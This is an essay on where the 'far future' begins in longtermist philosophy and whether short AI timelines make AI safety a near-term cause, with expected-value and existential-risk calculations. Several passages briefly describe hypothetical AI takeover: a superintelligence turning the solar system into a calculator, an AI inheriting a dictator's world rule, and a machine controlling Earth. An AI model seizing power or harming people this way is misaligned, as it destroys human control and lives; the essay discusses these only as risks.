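# Where the long-term future begins, and whether short AI timelines make the longtermist label unnecessary for AI safety

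## The question and the ideas it rests on

Longtermism is the view that one of the key moral priorities of our time is to influence the long-term future for the better. One cause its defenders recommend is AI safety, which covers technical research on making AI systems do what people intend and policy work on getting countries and companies to develop those systems cooperatively. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) discusses AI under the heading "Longtermist initiatives", together with asteroid deflection and protection against engineered pandemics. It suggests a hundred years from now as the line between the short term and the long term. Yet many forecasters expect the AI systems that worry these philosophers to arrive well before then, within the lifetimes of today's adults. If such a system killed people on a large scale, it would kill people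 alive now.

AI safety seems not to fit the longtermist label. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) distinguish longtermism from the familiar advice to take a long view of climate change or poverty. That advice typically looks decades or perhaps a century ahead, whereas longtermists take seriously the effects of present actions thousands or even millions of years from now. An AI disaster in the 2040s would fall well within the shorter range. Why it might still count as a far-future concern depends on the meaning of a few terms, several of which writers use loosely.

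### Longtermism and strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Plain longtermism takes those effects seriously without requiring that they rank first. A government that treated distant generations as one serious concern among several would be acting on longtermism, but it could still reject the strong version. Some writers, including Greaves and Tarsney in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, use "longtermism" for the strong thesis, so readers have to check which view a writer means.

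*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the fullest statement of the strong view. It splits the view into a claim about value (the "axiological" version) and a claim about what people ought to do (the "deontic" version). The first could be true without the second, because many moral views do not require a person to do whatever has the best effects. For example, if a child asks a passer-by to wade into a pond for her football, wading in may have the best effects overall, but he may still be free to refuse in order to keep his clothes dry.

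The axiological version holds that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything from some time *t* after the decision, and they suggest 100 years for *t*. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual spends money that is not restricted to any cause, and which career an individual chooses. The claim is comparative, and they say they do not think the good available in the near future is small in absolute terms.

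### Expected value

Since nobody knows how the future will go, these arguments use expected values. An expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300, or £3, although the ticket pays either £300 or nothing.

They then apply the same method to people. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the Earth should stay habitable, and suppose ten billion people live in each century. Over those ten million centuries, 100,000 trillion people would live, so the expected number is a thousandth of that, or 100 trillion. This is a minimum, because it leaves out everyone who would live in the other 99.9% of cases. Unusually, the whole estimate comes from a scenario assumed to be very unlikely.

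### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover, and he reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and beyond recovery. He gave the example of a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade, which would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover. His list of ways humanity might die out already included superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. He imagined one that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

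Extinction is the simplest case. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds the permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape. Greaves and MacAskill describe how AI might produce such a dystopia. In their scenario, an authoritarian leader whose country is the first to build superintelligence uses it to take over the world, and before he dies he passes control to an AI system that shares his goals. Entering a lasting state like this, in which the rulers or values are fixed, is called lock-in.

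Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidates and asks, among other things, whether to measure such a catastrophe by the potential humanity loses or by the expected value it loses. The usual definitions set no date, so a catastrophe next year and one in five thousand years are equally existential if the damage is permanent. The word "potential" does point toward the future, and Bostrom noted that anyone who counts the welfare of future generations has to multiply the harm by a further factor, whose size depends on whether, and how steeply, they discount later benefits.

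### Transformative AI and AI timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a scale "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the first full explanation of the term, including the wording quoted here. Because the definition describes an effect on the world and leaves open what kind of machine produces it, the term overlaps with artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and with superintelligence, but doesn't mean the same as either.

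In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who come across the definition of transformative AI misunderstand it, and understandably so. Examples help a little, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, or AI that makes major contributions to science and engineering. But after discussing rival definitions, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes that it remains "far from obvious" how such advances would add up to a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

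AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI, or some similar milestone, will arrive. They usually give the probability that it will arrive by a certain year. Two people who give different years may be forecasting different milestones, so they may not disagree. How soon someone expects transformative AI is also separate from how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe. For example, someone can expect it within ten years and think a catastrophe very unlikely.

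### Do people who never exist count as a loss?

If everyone died in 2045, billions of people would lose the rest of their lives, and a possibly enormous number of others would never be born. Whether their absence is a further loss is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more well-being in total. Adding good lives makes the world better, so the missing generations are a loss, and a very large one if the future would have been long. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. A person who never exists is not worse off than she would have been, so failing to create happy people is not in itself a loss. Greaves's 2017 survey, *Population axiology*, quotes the philosopher Jan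 Narveson's slogan for this idea: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Another option is the average view, on which only average well-being matters. Greaves and Ord observe that the continuation of humanity is then a matter of relative indifference.

An asteroid calculation shows how much it matters whether future people are counted. Greaves and colleagues use an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion expected future people, that reduction is equivalent to saving 50 million lives, at $400 each. If only the eight billion people alive today are counted, the same reduction saves at most 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each or more.

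Presentism, which counts only people alive now, is one of several person-affecting views that Greaves lists. Others also count at least some future people. Suppose that a dictatorship set up in 2045 makes life miserable for everyone born in 2200. The population in 2200 will be large with or without the dictatorship, but it will consist of different individuals, because so large a change in history alters who meets whom and who has children. A presentist gives the misery of those people no weight. The approach that Greaves and MacAskill call "wide" does give it weight, because it pairs the people in one outcome with the people in the other and compares their lives pair by pair, whether or not they are the same individuals. On a stricter approach, two outcomes that contain different people cannot be ranked at all.

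Greaves finds serious objections to each of these theories. She also describes a series of proofs, each showing that no theory can satisfy every condition in a set that most people find compelling.

### Three questions under one heading

People who say AI safety is not really a longtermist cause could mean that the danger is too near to count as part of the far future. They could also mean that the work is worth doing for the sake of people alive today, whatever one thinks about later generations. Or they may dislike the word "longtermist". These are different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

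Where the far future begins is a matter of definition, and Greaves and colleagues say the exact place of the line is not important. Greaves and MacAskill sort benefits by when the good occurs, not by when the action or disaster occurs. Suppose a decision is made in 2026, the far future begins a hundred years later, and an AI catastrophe kills everyone in 2045. The deaths, and the loss of everything people would have enjoyed up to 2126, are near-future effects. The loss of whatever would have happened after 2126 is a far-future effect. How the badness divides between the two depends on one's view of population ethics. If only people now alive count, nearly all of it lies before 2126, because hardly any of them would have lived longer than that. On the total view, the division depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted and how many people would have lived.

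The choice of *t* doesn't settle whether AI safety needs far-future value to be worth doing. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much a given amount of work reduces the likelihood, what the work costs, and whose benefits are counted. "Worth doing" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the benefits exceed the costs or that no other use of the money would do more good. Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000. A safety programme that saved the lives of people alive today at $1 million each might look like a bargain to a rich country's transport ministry, but it would cost 250 times as much per life as bednets. Two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the programme is worth doing, because one judges it by the ministry's standard and the other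 compares it with bednets.

Whether "longtermist" is a good name for people who do this work depends on what they believe and on what listeners take the word to mean. Longtermism could be true and the name still be a poor one, if most of the people it covers do the work for other reasons. For example, one engineer might work on AI safety because she is afraid for her children, and think strong longtermism is false. Her colleague might accept strong longtermism and do the same job for the sake of people a million years from now. Their work would appear on the same list of longtermist initiatives, but the word would describe only the colleague's moral outlook.

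## 2003 to 2025: how a time threshold entered the definitions

The first arguments for giving the far future priority did not include a date on which it begins. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that because a vast number of people would live if civilisation settled the stars, total utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should make raising the probability of such settlement their top priority. The total includes the well-being of someone born in 2060 in the same way as that of someone born a billion years later, so Bostrom did not need a date to separate them.

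The main thesis of Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, sets no time threshold either. As Greaves and MacAskill quote it, what matters most in expectation is to do what is best for the path along which our descendants develop "over the coming millions, billions, and trillions of years". That phrase gives a scale but leaves open where the far future starts, because the coming millions of years begin now.

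According to Steele (2022), in *Longtermism*, MacAskill coined the name "longtermism" in 2017. His definition makes the long-run future a moral priority but does not specify how far off the long run is. This is harmless if the claim is only that the long run matters a great deal. But if the claim is that an action's long-run effects outweigh all its other effects, readers need to know which effects count as long-run.

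### 2019: "100 or even 1000 years"

Greaves and MacAskill made that stronger claim in the first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper dated September 2019. They argued that in a wide class of decisions, the best option given what people know at the time is one of a fairly small set of options with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. They defined the very long-run future as the future from a time *t* onwards, where *t* is "a surprisingly long time from now (say, 100 or even 1000 years)".

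Their running example is Shivani, a philanthropist who wants to spend $10,000 in whatever way would most improve the world. They wrote that in evaluating actions, one can "in the first instance often simply ignore" all effects in the first hundred, or even thousand, years. Short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers", so Shivani would consider this decade mainly when choosing between grants that look equally good for people in the year 4000.

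A short calculation shows why the choice between 100 and 1,000 made little difference to them. Take two actions, and let ΔS be the average yearly difference in expected value between them up to *t*. Let ΔL be the average yearly difference after *t*, and let T be the number of years until the counting stops. The total difference is then

t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL.

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years at a constant population, which gives an expected future of ten million years. If *t* is 100 years, the far future is about 100,000 times as long as the near future. Of two actions, the one that is better for the far future is therefore better overall unless its yearly advantage after *t* is less than 1/100,000 of its yearly disadvantage before *t*. They call this "a very low bar". If *t* is 1,000 years, the fraction rises to 1/10,000, which is still low.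 They say the calculation is not a proof, because it does not show that anyone today can influence the very long-run future at all.

### A line that moves with the decision-maker

The advice to ignore the first thousand years drew an objection in 2020. The thousand years are counted from the time of each decision, so the line moves forward as time passes. Suppose a woman will be born in 3050. For someone deciding in 2026, the line falls in 3026, so she belongs to the far future and her interests help settle what is best. By 2150 the line has reached 3150, and her whole life probably falls before it. From then on, all decision-makers, including everyone she will ever meet, may begin by ignoring her. The same applies to everyone else. If every generation followed the advice, each would neglect the next thousand years. On the harshest version of the objection, people could treat their contemporaries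 however they liked, provided they did not add to existential risk.

One reply is that strong longtermism compares the sizes of benefits and does not give nearer people less weight. In the 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill assume that an action's consequences matter equally whenever they occur, after allowing for how predictable they are. The woman born in 3050 therefore counts for as much in 3060 as she did in 2026. A house buyer may disregard the price of the doormat without believing that a pound spent on doormats is worth less than any other pound. As for mistreating one's contemporaries, the argument in the 2021 version relies on far-future benefits that are "attainable without net near-future harm", so it does not support an option that does more harm than good before *t*.

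The other reply is that strong longtermism need not hold "forever", because it is a claim about decisions people face today and depends on facts that can change. Suppose humanity had only 1,000 years left and the far future began after 100. The far future would be only nine times as long as the near future, so an action that was better for the coming century would be better overall if its yearly advantage in that century was more than nine times its yearly disadvantage later. Strong longtermism could also become false if people got much better at helping the near future and no better at helping the far future, or if the world entered a persistent state, a condition that is likely to last extremely long once it begins. After extinction nobody would be left to make decisions, and after a good future was locked in there might be little for later generations to change.

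These replies answer the charge of permanent neglect, but they don't show that the neglect would end soon. On the 2019 figures, the expected future ten thousand years from now would still be more than 99.8% of its present length. If nothing else changed, hundreds of successive generations could conclude that the far future should come first whenever they had money to spend on any cause. The moving line is not the reason, because the benefits after a line fixed permanently at the year 3026 would be just as large in comparison. Anyone troubled by the conclusion has to dispute the comparison itself, for example by denying that anyone can predictably improve the world ten thousand years from now.

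### 2021: one hundred years

In the June 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill suggest only 100 years for *t*, and they drop both the figure of 1,000 and the sentence about tie-breakers. They also count *t* from "the point of decision" instead of "now", which makes it explicit that the start of the far future depends on when the decision is made. For a decision in 2050, the far future starts in 2150.

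They still say that, where their thesis holds, one can identify the near-best options by looking "in the first instance" only at far-future effects, but they no longer say that near-future effects do little except break ties. They also say that an option can deliver large benefits without being near-best for the far future. They accept that handing out bednets might be the best way of making the far future go well, though they think this unlikely.

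The opening pages changed too. The 2019 version said that people essentially never think about how their actions might influence civilisation "hundreds of thousands of years hence". The 2021 version changed this to "hundreds or thousands of years hence" and made exceptions for climate change and nuclear waste. Nuclear waste also illustrates the effect of the new figure. If engineers seal a waste store in 2026 and so prevent a leak in 2400, the benefit falls in the near future under a thousand-year threshold and in the far future under a hundred-year one.

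### Cut-offs elsewhere

Not everyone followed them to the shorter figure. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the far future is so hard to predict that near-term effects should decide what people do after all. He mentions 1,000 years and a million years as natural places for the boundary, and chooses 1,000, which puts it in the year 3022. He also gives a reason for having a boundary. In the near future, people have enough detailed information to model the effects of particular actions. Beyond it they can predict at most general trends, such as the spread of civilisation over a larger region of space. On this account the boundary marks a change in what people can know, so it could reasonably fall earlier for some subjects than for others. (Tarsney also uses the letter *t* differently. He sets *t* = 0 at the boundary and counts forward, so that *t* = 6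 means the year 3028.)

In Tarsney's model the boundary affects the results. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending $1 million on reducing risks to civilisation, for instance through research on new pathogens, and he assumes that the research does no good before 3022. If it stopped a pandemic that would have killed everyone next year, its estimated value would leave out the eight billion lives saved and include only the benefit of civilisation being more likely to exist from 3022 onwards. Tarsney makes this assumption because he wants to test longtermism on empirical assumptions that are unfavourable to it.

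*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* also uses the length of the near future to estimate how much $1 million achieves. A footnote in the published version estimates that this sum buys 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. From that share, the paper derives an increase of 2 in 100 trillion in the probability that civilisation exists at the thousand-year boundary. If the boundary were 100 years away, the share would be ten times as large, and the same method would give ten times the increase.

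In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) argues that longtermism holds for fewer decisions than its defenders suppose, without setting a cut-off for when the long-term future begins. He uses the 2019 wording, "very long-run future", in both this and a later version of the paper, and writes of "centuries or millennia" when he discusses forecasting. The lack of a figure matters little to his argument, because many of the effects he discusses fade before any of the proposed cut-offs. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences between the most and least affected areas on standard economic indicators.

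The choice of threshold affects how we classify effects that persist. Some economists argue that the African slave trade has lastingly reduced social trust in the regions it hit hardest. If they are right, the effect has lasted for well over a century but less than a thousand years, so it would count as far-future under the 2021 threshold but near-future under Tarsney's. Thorstad warns that only a few dozen such findings exist and that many are controversial.

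In their introduction to *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Greaves and colleagues write of timescales from thousands to billions of years. These numbers describe how far ahead an effect may matter, not where the far future starts. Reading them as a starting point would leave the period from 100 to 1,000 years ahead unclassified. Greaves has given figures for both. She and MacAskill also wrote the volume's second chapter, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists as *The Case for Strong Longtermism*.

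| Author | Year | Cut-off | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead | 2013 | none in the main thesis | – |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 2019 | "say, 100 or even 1000 years" | now |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 2021 | "say, 100 years" | the point of decision |
| Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley | 2021 | 100 years | now |
| Thorstad | 2021 | none | – |
| Tarsney | 2022 | 1,000 years | the present (so the year 3022) |
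| Greaves and colleagues | 2025 | none; a scale of thousands to billions of years | – |

An AI catastrophe in 2045 would be in the near future under every cut-off in the table, but whether some of its effects were too would depend on the cut-off. Suppose that it killed everyone, and that ten billion people would otherwise have lived in each later century. About 90 billion of them would have lived between 2126 and 3026. For someone who decides in 2026 and counts their absence as a loss, that loss is in the far future if the cut-off is 100 years and in the near future if it is 1,000.

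## 2021: what the threshold does in the argument for strong longtermism

Placing the start of the far future a hundred years from now makes the 2021 thesis harder to defend. If the far future began next week, it would contain almost everything anyone cares about, and hardly anybody would deny that it matters most. Each year that Greaves and MacAskill add to the near future moves some good from the far-future side of the comparison to the near-future side. Thornley writes in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, that they take their claims to be true "even when" the line falls a surprisingly long time from now. An AI catastrophe in 2035 would come well before that line, but whether it would count against the thesis depends on what the thesis compares.

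### Rank, size and the benefit ratio

Greaves and MacAskill defend the axiological thesis that the near-best options overall are also near-best for the far future, and that those options do much more good after *t* than before it.

The claim about rank could be true when the claim about size is false. Suppose one charity does 100 units of good in the near future and 10 in the far future, while another does 50 and 5. The first charity does more good in both periods, but it does ten times as much good before *t* as after it. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad sets cases like this aside. He calls an option "swamping" if its expected far-future benefits exceed the expected near-future effects of every available option. He focuses his criticism on the view that the best option is often a swamping one, because that version departs furthest from what people already do.

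To support both claims, Greaves and MacAskill argue for a condition they call the benefit ratio. It holds if the largest expected far-future benefit anyone can obtain without doing net harm in the near future is many times larger than the largest expected near-future benefit anyone can obtain. They measure benefits against a baseline in which the money is wasted.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose no option does more than 1 unit of good in the near future, and some option does 10 units in the far future without net harm before *t*. The best option overall is then worth at least 10. If "near-best" means worth at least 90% of the best, every near-best option is worth at least 9. At most 1 of those 9 units is near-future good, so at least 8 are far-future good. Every near-best option therefore does at least eight times as much good after *t* as before it, and achieves at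 least 80% of the 10 units available for the far future.

The claim about rank needs the words "without net harm". Suppose we add an option that does 20 units of good in the far future and 15 units of harm in the near future. It is worth only 5 overall, so nobody should choose it. But it doubles the most that anyone could do for the far future, so the best option overall now achieves only half of that maximum, and the claim about rank fails. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove that claim only for a set of options that excludes those that do net harm before *t*. The claim about size holds even with those options included.

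The proof also assumes that near-future and far-future good can be calculated separately and then added. This assumption, called time-separability, nearly follows from the total view, because a sum can be split at any date. It doesn't follow from the average view, where the value that a happy generation adds in 2300 depends on how well off everyone before it was, so the value of the far future can't be calculated without considering the near future. Greaves and MacAskill make the assumption for convenience and say that their argument doesn't need it.

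The argument still has to show that the ratio of far-future to near-future benefits is large. For the near future, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* uses bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, it uses three estimates of the expected number of future people. The main estimate is 10^24, the low estimate is 10^18, and the restricted estimate is 10^14. The last assumes ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, with no settlement of space and no conscious computers.

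| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 lives | 0.00003 lives |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million lives | 200 lives | 0.02 lives |
| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 lives | 0.025 lives | 0.025 lives |

On the restricted estimate, bednets do slightly better than pandemic preparation and much better than further asteroid detection. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had tracked most of the large nearby asteroids by 2012, did better than bednets, at 0.05 lives per $100, but that money is already spent. Among the paper's examples of work that still needs money, only AI safety beats bednets on this estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill say the AI figures rest on no hard quantitative evidence. So a donor who expects neither space settlement nor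 digital minds has to rely on the AI case to favour such work over bednets, and AI is also where disaster may be closest.

### When a disaster happens and when its costs fall

The thesis can apply to disasters that happen soon. In the asteroid calculation, Greaves and MacAskill use the chance of an impact in the next 100 years. In the pandemic calculation, they assume that the spending lowers the risk only during the next 100 years. Their AI figure is for the coming century. All these disasters would happen before *t*, but the benefits of preventing them count as far-future benefits when the people who benefit would live after *t*. If early disasters could not harm the far future, none of the paper's examples of extinction risk would support the thesis.

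Suppose that everyone dies in 2035, and that on the restricted estimate ten billion people would otherwise have lived in each century. For someone who decides in 2026, the near future ends in 2126. The extinction wipes out about nine billion lives' worth in the last 91 years of the near future, and just under 100 trillion lives after that. On the total view, more than 99.99% of the loss falls in the far future, although the extinction happens in the near future.

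Suppose instead that AI arrives much later and the extinction happens in 2120. The loss after 2126 is the same as before, but the loss before 2126 falls to six years, or about 600 million lives. Bringing the disaster forward from 2120 to 2035 therefore adds more than eight billion lives to the near-future benefit of preventing it, without reducing the far-future benefit. The far-future loss is about 170,000 times the near-future loss if extinction happens in 2120, and about 11,000 times if it happens in 2035. Both ratios are large enough for the thesis. Neither depends on how effective the safety work is, since a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million multiplies both losses by one in a million.

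Short timelines could still make bednets the wrong benchmark. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a more speculative option might do more for the near future than bednets do, and AI safety might be that option. The near-future side of the benefit ratio would then rise, but the ratio would remain large, because AI safety would do thousands of times as much good over the rest of the restricted estimate's million years as over the next hundred.

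The claim about rank, however, shows that far-future effects are "the most important" only if the matching claim about near-future effects is false. Greaves and MacAskill say they believe it is false but do not argue for this. Suppose AI safety turned out to be the best use of money for the next century as well as for the far future. A donor who looked only at the next century would then reach the same shortlist as one who looked only at later centuries. The claim about rank would be true but would give the far future no special standing, and only the claim about size would still set it apart.

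Greaves and MacAskill borrow the phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence" for the idea that bednets might be best for the far future as well as the near term. It would be odd for one option to come top on two unrelated measures. Such a convergence is less suspicious for AI safety if timelines are short, because the two measures are then closely related. The same event would kill the people alive in 2035 and prevent the births of everyone after them.

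### When the choice of threshold changes the answer

As in the 2019 calculation, the choice of threshold hardly matters if the future is long. On the restricted estimate, 0.01% of future lives fall in the near future with a threshold of 100 years, and 0.1% with a threshold of 1,000 years.

But the future might be short. Suppose that every century has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of human extinction, and count the present century in full. The next century is then worth (1 − r)v in expectation, the one after it (1 − r)²v, and so on. Everything after the present century adds up to

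v × (1 − r) / r.

With a threshold of 100 years, the near future is worth *v*, so the ratio of far-future to near-future value is (1 − r)/r. With a threshold of 1,000 years the near future contains ten centuries, and the ratio becomes

(1 − r)^10 / [1 − (1 − r)^10].

These are the ratios in which the benefits divide when someone prevents an extinction that was about to happen.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected length of the future | Far to near, *t* = 100 years | Far to near, *t* = 1,000 years |
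|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 9,999 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 999 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 99 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 6 | 6 centuries | 5 to 1 | 0.19 to 1 |

The top row is the restricted estimate in another form, since a constant risk of one in 10,000 per century gives an expected future of 10,000 centuries. The bottom row applies Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe this century to all later centuries, though Ord expects those to be less dangerous.

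In that row, the threshold determines whether most of the value lies in the near or the far future. About five-sixths of the value lies in the far future with a threshold of 100 years, but only about one-sixth does with a threshold of 1,000 years. Both calculations assume the same chance of humanity surviving each century and the same value for each century. Most of the value lies in the near future if the risk is above about 6.7% a century with the 1,000-year threshold, or above 50% with the 100-year threshold.

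Even 5 to 1 is a thin margin for the thesis that far-future benefits are "much larger". If AI safety were also the best option for the near future, the benefit ratio would be 5 instead of 10, and the proof would guarantee only that near-best options do 3.5 times as much good after *t* as before it. Greaves and MacAskill do not say how large the multiple has to be, but their calculations involve multiples in the thousands and millions.

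### What it is worth to lower a constant risk

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) uses the same constant-risk model, taken from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, an action that cuts this century's extinction risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged is worth exactly *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century of human life. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%.

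The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to save the world, but shortens the expected future after that. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving the century by 2 percentage points. Survivors can expect five more centuries, so the expected gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survivors can expect fifty more centuries, so the expected gain is again a tenth of a century.

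Thorstad argues that "existential risk pessimism", the belief that the risk is about 20% this century, does not strengthen the case for prevention and, if anything, weakens it. People who want to reduce existential risk often assume the opposite and cite the high risk as a reason for the work. But an action that lowers the risk by one percentage point, rather than by a given proportion, is worth 0.05 of a century if the risk starts at 20% and 5 centuries if it starts at 0.2%.

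Thorstad also considers the more generous assumption that each century is worth more than the last because humanity grows. This makes preventing extinction worth more, but a high risk cancels most of the increase. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950 present centuries if the risk is 0.2% per century, and 4.5 if it is 20%. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, adds growth with the cube, which might describe a civilisation that settled space in every direction at a steady speed. At 20% risk the figure is then about 60 centuries. Thorstad doubts that such growth would start soon enough to matter or continue for long, and he points out that demographers expect the population to shrink.

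Lowering the risk in every future century also helps little unless the reduction is large. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in all future centuries would be worth only five-ninths of one century, while cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries.

These results are less damaging to AI safety than they may look. If ten billion people live in a century, a programme that removed 1% of this century's extinction risk would be worth a hundred million lives on the simplest version of the model, which is a very large benefit by the standards of ordinary government spending. Thorstad is attacking the claim that such work has *astronomical* value, and he accepts that some of it may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today. In *High risk, low reward* he argues that if the risk is high and stays high, preventing extinction may not do enough good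 after *t* to support strong longtermism in many of the decisions people face.

### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation enters a dangerous period when its technology becomes powerful enough to destroy it, and that some civilisations get through. Thorstad calls the claim that humanity is in such a period, and will be much safer afterwards, the time of perils hypothesis. He adds it to the model by supposing that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a much lower level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

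f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe,

where V_safe is the value of the future for a civilisation that has come through the danger. The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it can never exceed *f* × *v*. The rest is the gain from reaching safety. It multiplies the chance that the action makes the difference this century (f × r) by the chance of surviving the dangerous centuries that remain, and then by the value of what lies beyond.

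The table shows the value, measured in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. To show why the period must be short, Thorstad imagines a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, she should spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the days she has. The later risk must be very low because, with two dangerous centuries, a fall from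 20% to 1% raises the value of the action only to 1.6 centuries.

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall and finds them all inconclusive:

- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would cut the risk so far or so fast. He considers unity, one of the virtues Ord hopes for. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government of all humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as such a country has now. That would give it at most twenty times as much reason to act.
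- **Growth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. A society that used its resources optimally would move workers and research into safety until the risk fell towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument of the three. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the risk, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most, AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. And countries may not use their resources optimally, since each would rather leave the cost of protecting the world to the others.
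- **Space.** Settlements on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century, so removing them would barely change his total of one in six. A superintelligent machine that had taken control of the Earth would be unlikely to find a colony on Mars much of an obstacle.

The objections don't settle how dangerous the distant future will be. They remove some reasons for expecting safety, but the assumption that the risk will stay at 20% for thousands of years also needs an argument. Thorstad's short argument for it is that technology made the present dangerous and future technology will be more powerful.

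He also leaves out the reason that bears most directly on AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He mentions this idea in a footnote but says the question is too large for the paper. People with short timelines often have something like it in mind. If the danger ended with the present century and the risk then fell to 0.01%, the formula would make a one-tenth cut in this century's risk worth about 200 centuries. This holds only if that AI also protects humanity from engineered diseases, war and whatever people invent thousands of years from now.

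A person who thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false may still find that it accounts for most of the value she puts on reducing risk. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and thinks that otherwise the risk will stay at 20% for ever. She should value the one-tenth cut at about 16 centuries (0.1 × 160, plus 0.9 × 0.1). If she gives the favourable case a chance of one in a thousand, the value falls to about a quarter of a century. She could raise it again by imagining a still safer future, but then she would be relying on a very small probability of an enormous benefit. Using a different model, Tarsney similarly concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views about the world it depends heavily on minuscule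 probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill list the worry about such probabilities among the weakest points of their own argument.

### Washing out and persistent states

A more general doubt is that the effects of present actions fade, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the expected difference between two actions shrinks so quickly over time that most of it comes from the near future. If that were true of every option, the benefit ratio claim would fail, and the thesis with it, however many people the far future contained.

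The hypothesis is about the effects people can expect when they make a decision. A trip to the shops may change history by affecting who is later born. But nobody can tell beforehand whether the change will be for the better, so the expected difference in value between going and staying at home is close to zero after a few years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that expected effects wash out in many decisions, but their thesis requires only that some options have effects that don't.

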